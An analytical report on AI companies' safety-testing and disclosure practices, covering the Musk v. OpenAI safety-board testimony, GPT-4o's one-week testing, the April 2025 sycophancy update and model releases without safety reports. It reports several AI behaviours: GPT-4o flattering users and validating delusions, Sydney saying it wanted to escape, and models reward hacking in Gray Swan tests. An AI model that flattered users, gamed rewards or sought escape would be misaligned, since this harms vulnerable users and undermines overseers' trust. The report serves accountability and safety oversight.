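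The jury's rejection of Musk's lawsuit, which Tabios (2026) reported on 19 May in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, did not resolve the disputes about the safety board. Musk's original complaint contained 26 claims, but only two went to trial, breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*. The jury was also advisory, so its finding did not bind the judge. In his closing argument, Molo based the breach claim on OpenAI's turn to profit after Musk had donated $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. A juror could therefore reject that claim while believing all of Murati's testimony about the safety board.

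### Does a skipped review matter if the model was harmless?

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified on the same day the jury saw McCauley's deposition. TechCrunch reported her view that the India release posed little risk in itself but set a bad precedent. One could reply that if the model was harmless, the safety board would have approved it, so skipping the review did no harm.

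But nobody knows beforehand which models are harmless. Suppose that one model in fifty would cause serious harm if a company released it without review. A company that skips ten reviews in a row has a 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, chance of seeing no serious harm. Its managers would probably conclude that the reviews had been a waste of time, although they had run an 18% risk of serious harm. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten harmless releases would show only that the rate of serious harm is below about 26%. The India test was a single release, so its outcome is almost no evidence about whether skipping reviews is safe.

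Users in the India test were complaining of hostile replies in November 2022. The following February, The New York Times published a conversation in which Sydney told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. None of this was catastrophic, but if the safety board had approved the India test as a trial, it would have had good reason to ask for the results before Microsoft offered the chatbot more widely. It is impossible to know whether the board would have asked for them or delayed the launch.

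A better argument for leniency is that it was fair to ask whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a joint review. The companies' own thresholds implied that some models did not, and a modest revision of a model that had already passed might reasonably be exempt. But an exemption should rest on accurate facts, and by Murati's account, Altman misstated the most important one, which was what the lawyers had decided.

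Campbell's claim about precedent is plausible but harder to establish. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo did follow the India test, but Microsoft was responsible for the test and Altman for the alleged false statement, so the test need not have encouraged the statement. Murati's insistence on a review also suggests that the rule still had some force at OpenAI in 2023. A breach may even strengthen a rule if the company investigates, holds the review late and tells its directors. That does not seem to have happened after the India test, which the researcher Jacob Hilton described as "kind of completely ignored", according to Madhyamam.

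Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was stricter than Campbell. He testified that a non-profit's directors could not accept a chief executive releasing a model unreviewed and misleading others about the need for review, even if the model turned out to be safe. Safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission, and he thought it equally unacceptable for a chief executive to give directors incomplete or unreliable information. Microsoft's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, but one does not need to understand a model to object to a false report about its review. The stronger objections to his evidence are that he was assuming Molo's facts and that he estimated he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from Musk's side. Still, his point about reliable information holds even on Murati's version, in which the safety board saw the model because she did not take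 Altman's word.

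## GPT-4o, 2024–2025: short testing and an overridden warning

The disputes about the Deployment Safety Board concerned whether a review took place. OpenAI did test GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, but critics of its May 2024 launch objected that staff had about a week for the most serious tests and that the launch date was already set. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite some of its own testers' misgivings, and withdrew it within days.

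### One week in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. In July 2024 The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) cited three anonymous sources in reporting that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The sources said OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

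A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that testing was done in a single week. He said this was long enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The two sides disagree only about whether a week was enough.

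The party is weak evidence that the tests couldn't have changed the release, since companies plan celebrations ahead and can cancel them. What OpenAI would have done with a bad result matters more, and the representative had a fairly good answer to that. In April, he and the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team also held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

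A fallback like this makes problems easier to report, because a tester who finds one is asking executives to switch versions rather than cancel a launch. But someone still has to recognise the problem in time, and the preparedness team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

There is also a technical defence of testing the final model for only a week. If staff have already tested a slightly older snapshot thoroughly and it stayed far below every danger threshold, they only need to confirm that little has changed. An unhurried test of a nearly finished model may well be more informative than a rushed test of the final one. This defence depends on how much earlier testing took place and how far below the thresholds the model stayed, and OpenAI's later publications provide information about both.

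### What the system card added

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, almost three months after the text launch. According to the card, the framework's evaluations had run throughout training, with "a final sweep before model launch". By that account, the rushed week of testing was the end of a longer process.

Under the framework, a "high" rating in any of four risk categories blocked release until safeguards brought it down to "medium". The Safety Advisory Group recommended "low" for three of the categories, and the test results mostly support this. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each of 172 hacking exercises and solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources. A longer test would probably have produced the same rating, because the margins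 were so wide.

The group recommended a "borderline medium" rating for persuasion, the fourth category. Political articles and chatbot conversations from GPT-4o were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI had registered its thresholds in advance, so it could not easily dismiss those three results afterwards. A medium rating still allowed release, and on the published evidence OpenAI followed its own rule.

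Some of the evidence in the card came too late to affect the decision to release the text model. More than 100 outside testers worked from early March to late June, by which time the text model had been public for weeks. METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, began their assessments only after the text release. Their findings were reassuring. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the ability to carry out long tasks independently, and Apollo thought GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming against its overseers.

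The card also reports that during early testing, OpenAI noticed people using language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these instances appeared benign and promised further study, but the observation became more important later. Emotional reliance was not one of the framework's four categories, so a result about it could not change the model's risk score.

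### From months to days

After the GPT-4o launch, Held said OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the time had shrunk. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for evaluations, according to the summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 model had days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

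Automation can shorten the time it takes to put thousands of fixed questions to a model. It helps much less with trials that need human volunteers, or with noticing a problem nobody has written a question for. But GPT-4's six months probably include the period when Microsoft was already trying the model on Bing users in India, so they overstate how long it was tested before the public used it.

OpenAI also revised its safety framework that month. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported on 16 April that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Persuasion had been the only category in which GPT-4o scored above "low". The change probably made no difference to the GPT-4o update nine days later, because the old persuasion tests measured shifts in political opinion and were very unlikely to detect a chatbot that flattered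 its users.

### How the update made GPT-4o flatter people

The main source for the April 2025 update is OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause lay in reinforcement learning, in which a model answers a prompt, the developer's software scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it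 separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If feedback has 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. Raising the weight to 30% leaves the candid answer ahead, by 7.1 to 6.9, but a second increase of the same size, to 40%, puts the flattering answer ahead, by 7.2 to 6.8. An engineer who tested either increase alone would have seen no problem.

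### The tests and the testers

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. They report that engineers created many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but most concerned malicious users seeking help with something harmful, and others covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. Results from the offline tests, which OpenAI runs on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees the model, generally looked good.

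OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get a new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, four employees told the Times.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off. According to the Times, the model was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language.

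The testers could not support their impression with a score, because no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged the behaviour, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own tests. It was also still researching emotional reliance, as it had promised in the GPT-4o system card, but had not made that research part of the release process either.

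Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team used the word on Slack but left it out of its formal feedback. But OpenAI's account suggests that the decision-makers received a vague warning, while the employees' account suggests that people inside the company had correctly named the problem before the launch. The Slack messages and their dates would show which account is closer to the truth.

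OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it released the update. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote. Because the company itself admits that it overrode the warning, this case is better established than most of those that depend on anonymous sources or litigation.

### Why the number beat the judgement

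The A/B test measured whether people liked the new version, and people tend to like flattery. A win was therefore, if anything, weak evidence that HH was sycophantic.

Suppose that 20% of candidate updates flatter users too much, and that a flattering candidate wins its A/B test 80% of the time while any other candidate wins 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a win raises the chance of excessive flattery from 20% to 29%. Suppose also that expert testers complain about 60% of the flattering candidates and 20% of the others. After a win and a complaint, the chance is about 55%. A manager who takes the win as reassurance, and so swaps the 80% and the 50%, arrives at only 32% after the same complaint. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the testers' opinions don't depend on the A/B result.)

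A larger A/B test would have measured users' preferences more precisely, but it still would not have shown whether the answers they preferred were good for them. Choosing the winner from a few candidates made this problem worse, because a candidate could win by flattering users. Repeated testing would remove the luck behind a best-of-27 score on Chatbot Arena, but a lead based on flattery would persist.

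OpenAI also had some reason to doubt the other favourable figure, the rate at which users came back. In autumn 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. More frequent use is therefore not automatically a sign of a better product, although the finding doesn't prove that heavy use harmed these users, since lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

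Numbers are also more persuasive in a meeting than a tester's report that a model feels wrong, because anyone can compare two percentages, but colleagues have to trust the tester's taste.

### The case for releasing it

The decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. HH had passed the safety tests, and the people who tried it liked it. The testers' objection was imprecise, at least as OpenAI describes it, and any change of personality will bother somebody. If a few employees veto what users prefer, they may be imposing their own taste on hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI could also reverse an update in about a day, which a developer cannot do once it has published a model's weights.

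The weakness in this defence is that OpenAI could have tested the complaint before choosing whether to release or shelve the update. Staff could have given the old and new versions the same few hundred bad business ideas and counted how often each version praised them. After the launch, a user tried something similar by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential".

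Being able to reverse an update also protects people less when a product has so many users. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. It later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the share was similar in April, that would be about 350,000 people. The update did not cause their symptoms, and not all of them necessarily used it, but a chatbot that validates every belief could reach many vulnerable users in even a few days.

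### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company accepted that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

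In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". That description was generous, because Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included the restored version, known as GG, which dated from late March. They report that OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received a wave of strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Neither post-mortem discusses the decision to go back to a version that also flattered users.

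### What OpenAI changed

In the second post-mortem, OpenAI reversed the approach it took in April. It committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems such as deception, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) or an unsuitable personality, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider an extra trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

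Willison (2025) had found the first explanation thin but was delighted with this one, which he compared to a good engineering report on an outage. The comparison is fair, because OpenAI explained the mechanism and admitted the mistake. But the new rule is incomplete as a release gate, because OpenAI gave no threshold for an unacceptable personality and did not say who decides when testers and metrics disagree. A manager could formally consider a tester's objection, as the rule requires, and still approve the launch.

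GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer, although that doesn't show that the new rule caused the improvement. OpenAI was still under commercial pressure. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures on which HH had done well.

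### What the lawsuits allege

Users, families and states have since sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, and several complaints cite the week of testing in May 2024. Courts have not established the allegations described here. Tech Justice Law (2025), in a complaint for the user Allan Brooks, alleged that Altman knowingly accelerated GPT-4o's launch while "deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols". Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week.

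Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before a Google release, which made proper testing "impossible", and that safety staff had demanded more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings.

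Some of these claims are better supported than others. OpenAI's representative confirmed the single week of testing. The Lines complaint does not independently corroborate the Post, because it quotes the same launch party remark that the Post had already published. The claim that Altman personally overruled the safety team goes further than the Post's account, in which the preparedness team had the leaders' support and a fallback plan. Establishing that claim would require internal messages or testimony.

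The plaintiffs must also show causation. The rushed tests concerned weapons, hacking, political persuasion and autonomy, so spending more time on them would probably not have revealed that the model could encourage a delusion. The plaintiffs could reply that a less hurried company would have followed up the signs of attachment its testers had noticed. That argument, about which tests OpenAI chose to run, seems stronger than the argument that a week was too short. The April 2025 update also cannot explain every case, since Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents filed a wrongful-death suit, died two weeks before its release.

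Eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, Mint (2026) reported. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, and that the harms were foreseeable. Arizona alleges that the company concealed features that make the chatbot "uniquely sycophantic", according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them, which does not address the claim about testing.

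The sycophancy post-mortems show that OpenAI released the April update despite its testers' misgivings, but explained this publicly within about a week. It is therefore harder to argue that OpenAI concealed the problem with that update than that it concealed the risk beforehand, when it had been discussing sycophancy internally "for a while". According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for information about sycophancy in June 2026. Internal records from the months before the update could show who knew of the problem and what they did about it.

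## Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 Pro: releases without a published safety report

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI released four models without publishing a safety report by launch day. Google said a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was coming. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not advanced enough to need one, and seems to have treated GPT-5.4 Pro as a variant of a model that already had one. An adviser to xAI said the company had run tests on Grok 4, but gave no results. All three companies had publicly promised to be open about their safety testing.

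### The promises of 2023 and 2024

At a White House meeting in July 2023, several leading developers, including Google and OpenAI, promised to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the best models of the time. Under the main terms quoted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), these reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted", covering dangerous capabilities as far as companies could responsibly disclose them, and "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment".

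In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their safety evaluations, unless doing so would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to share more detailed information with their home governments and to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments take part in assessing a model's risks.

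The White House promise covers only models that exceed the state of the art, and the Seoul promise has an exception for commercial secrets. The wording that Nolan and Kahn quote sets no deadline, so a company can publish weeks after launch and still claim to have kept its promise. By then, users have already had to decide whether to rely on the model, and critics have lost the chance to object before its release.

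### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a report three weeks late

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and presented it as its most capable model. The launch announcement did not contain the word "safety", according to Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, and Google did not publish a model card with it. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model, although the Seoul commitments cover that question.

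Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. It was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager". He noted that it lacked results from red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two explanations he considered. Google might not have finished its tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of holding back the results until the model's full release. If the second explanation is right, Google withheld results from the public but not necessarily from the people who decided to release the model.

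Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments. It called Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview" and promised more detail once the final version was out. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says Google will publish a full technical report once per model family, and a separate report on dangerous capabilities is "coming soon". The "preview" label is a weak excuse, because Google was already making the model widely available to American college students.

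Google later published much more. In a comparison of eight developers' reports, the Future of Life Institute summarises tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro covering weapons, hacking, AI research and deception. The model reached none of the dangerous levels Google had defined, but it crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, which readers of the April card would have wanted to know. However, Google may have obtained this result from a later version of the model, so it does not prove that the company withheld bad news in March.

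In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Their complaint about the launch is fair given the spirit of the commitments, but the text sets no deadline for publishing a safety report, so the delay is hard to call a clear breach. Google's silence about government testers is harder to reconcile with the text.

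### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model" and would therefore get no separate system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI's reason was that its o3 and o4-mini models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

This explanation fits the wording of the White House promise, which covers only models more powerful than the state of the art, but it is weaker as a safety argument. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which was already rated "borderline medium" for persuasion, so the GPT-4o report could not show that GPT-4.1 stayed below the old thresholds. The report on o3 and o4-mini, which came out two days after GPT-4.1, covered different models with different training.

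In May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a Safety Evaluations Hub to publish results of its internal tests, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. Test scores can be useful, but they do not explain why the company considered the release safe. OpenAI does not seem to have published a system card for GPT-4.1 afterward.

### Grok 4: tests without results

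xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. It did not respond when Fortune asked whether one existed, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he did not give the results.

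Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". He wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for extra safeguards. Hendrycks's statement included none of this information, so even if it was completely accurate, the scores could have been excellent or alarming.

xAI did eventually publish a card, in a file dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch. According to the Future of Life Institute, the card covers biological and chemical knowledge, hacking, deception, persuasion and sycophancy, and the final tests used the version that xAI released. It does not classify the model under a safety framework or report any test of its ability to do AI research on its own. The card makes Hendrycks's claim more credible. But six weeks would also have been enough time to run such tests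 after the launch, so only dated test records could settle whether xAI had the results when it decided to release the model.

xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones. For six weeks its "public transparency" about testing Grok 4 consisted of an adviser's post on X.

### GPT-5.4 Pro: a card for the weaker version

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It released GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version for difficult tasks, the same day. OpenAI published some of Pro's scores on capability benchmarks, but the accompanying system card covered only Thinking.

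Two outside researchers accidentally ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on a set of biology research questions, at a cost of $6,000. Pro did considerably better than they expected, and they could find no published safety results to compare with theirs. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, the researchers argued that it was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of dangerous work, and that to the best of their knowledge OpenAI had released it without any safety tests.

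They had established only that no results were public. They acknowledged that OpenAI might have tested Pro internally, but would have bet "significant money" that it had not tested Pro as thoroughly as Thinking. They also thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for questions about weapons also applied to Pro.

The researchers first described this as the second such case, after GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. Readers pointed out that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, released in June 2025. OpenAI had said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, so the o3 card contained the full safety details. The researchers corrected their account and accepted that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra computation. They still recommended that a small outside team test such releases quickly, because the highest-scoring variant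 was the one without published safety results.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had already objected to the explanation for o3-pro. He argued that companies publish *system* cards because the model is not the only thing that matters. He also said that OpenAI should have been open about it if it had decided that a full assessment was not worth the time.

OpenAI's two exemptions are also hard to reconcile. It gave GPT-4.1 no system card because stronger models existed, but GPT-5.4 Pro, which was at or near the frontier, had no card of its own either.

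### When a variant needs new tests

The variant argument works when the new version has the same weights and safeguards and nothing has made it more capable. If OpenAI moved a model to different servers, for example, repeating a month of biological tests would produce no new information.

Pro is a harder case because it appears to produce several lines of reasoning for each question and select the best. Suppose that Thinking solves a dangerous laboratory problem in 10% of attempts, and that the developer's limit is 20%. If Pro makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct one, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If it picks out the correct attempt only half the time, it still succeeds about 28% of the time. In both cases Pro is well above the limit, although it uses the same weights as Thinking.

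If Thinking succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, however, eight attempts raise the figure to just 0.8%. The old test then gives good grounds for releasing Pro. (Attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller than in either calculation.)

Defenders of OpenAI's practice reasonably reply that any user can ask Thinking the same question eight times and have it choose the best answer, so a proper assessment of Thinking should already account for this. Some tests do allow repeated attempts. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each hacking exercise. If testers count a success on any attempt, the score is an upper limit on what a system can achieve by picking from eight answers, though a system that combines parts of several answers could exceed it. The argument fails altogether if the original test allowed only one attempt.

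In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI called the Thinking version's results "strong proxies" for Pro's and did not repeat most of the safety tests on Pro. But it did measure Pro's biological capabilities, because Thinking was near the "High" threshold in biology and OpenAI acknowledged that parallel computation could raise scores further. Testing Pro directly when Thinking is near a threshold is a sensible rule. OpenAI could have stated in the GPT-5.4 card whether it had applied this rule and what it had found.

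Google has gone further at least once. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, includes a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a mode that also spends more computation on each answer, but none for any later Deep Think mode, although a main model's card could cover one.

The variant argument is much weaker for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) changes the weights. Bankston worried that Google's promise of one full report per model family would leave out versions tuned for coding or cybersecurity. Such versions can behave very differently from the original model, so their developer should at least repeat the tests whose results the new training could affect.

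### Results with and without safeguards

Even a safety report published on time can omit half of the necessary evidence. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers must report both how capable a model is before they add safeguards and how often it helps with dangerous requests afterwards. The researchers, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, found that most companies reported only one of these.

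They demonstrated the problem with four older models and a set of questions about weapons-relevant chemistry. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they first used questions harmless enough not to be refused. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to the harmless versions | Compliance with the dangerous versions |
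|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

Both columns are needed because the first indicates how much depends on the safeguards and the second indicates how well they work. A report that gave only the first would make GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous, and one that gave only the second would make o1 look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro. If models are as accurate on the dangerous versions as on the harmless ones, GPT-4o would answer roughly 36% of the dangerous requests correctly, and o1 at most about 11%. If someone bypassed the models' refusals, o1's figure would rise to over 70%, but Gemini's only to 45%.

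The case study is a demonstration, and Bowen and colleagues say that their danger thresholds, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, are arbitrary. Making a weapon also takes much more than answering chemistry questions. But the comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is a good answer to OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o was much more willing to help with dangerous requests than o1, a more advanced reasoning model. A model behind the frontier can still have weaker safeguards, so its developer needs to test them.

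A model's test results without safeguards matter most when its developer publishes the weights, because users can then train away its refusals. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had given only a vague statement about weapons tests on Llama 3.1, and that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1.

### Reports since summer 2026

Publishing model cards has become more common, but it is often hard to establish when a company first published one. Google's list gives the day each card was last updated. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an independent index of 28 cards, gives only a month for each, which may be when the model was released.

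| Developer | Model | Date listed for the card |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 (latest update) |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 (latest update) |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Glimmer | August 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | August 2026 |
| Xiaomi | None listed | None |

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and last updated its card the same day, so the card must have been available by then. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but the date listed for its card doesn't show whether the card was two weeks late or was published on time and later revised. The same list gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and doesn't show that the first card appeared on 16 April.

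In November 2026, the blogger Zvi's *AI #195* mentioned two new Google models, Hydrogen and Neon. As of 23 November, Google's list had no entry for either. Free Systems' index has no card for Grok 4.7. It also has none for Grok 4.5 or Muse Spark 1.1, which *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists among the summer's new models. The index is a selection, so these gaps are a reason to look further and do not prove that no card exists.

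A published model card is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a card from its first day, but it did worse than Grok 4.7 when Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tested models for reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. Gemini did this 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Grok and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

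Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety results for 31 specific models, or 3.6%, and only nine models had them by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run private tests. The total also averages about 95 models per company, so it probably includes many minor variants that could reasonably rely on another model's report. Counting only flagship models would be fairer. Even so, SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

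Xiaomi was not among the nine companies and is also missing from the latest major comparison of developers, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D− and DeepSeek an F. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, xAI a D and DeepSeek a D−. For the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond either.

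These grades are useful for broad comparisons, but the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims. The information-sharing grade is a poor measure of safety reporting. One of its ten indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and none measures whether a report was available at launch. The institute could add the dates of each model's release and first safety report, which would have shown a gap of 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 42 days for Grok 4.

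## Meta's internal studies and a US government test: results obtained but not published

Court filings, whistleblowers and journalists have revealed four cases in which an organisation obtained results but did not publish them. Three concern Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the fourth concerns the US government. Two of the Meta cases are about social media and virtual reality, not AI models, but they show how a company that also develops AI models has treated unwelcome findings.

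### A week without Facebook

In late 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, designed an experiment known internally as Project Mercury. It planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using the apps. Random selection matters because unhappy people may use social media more, so a difference in happiness between users and non-users wouldn't by itself show that the apps caused it. Meta's researchers would work with the survey firm Nielsen and combine surveys with records of participants' activity on the apps and their phones.

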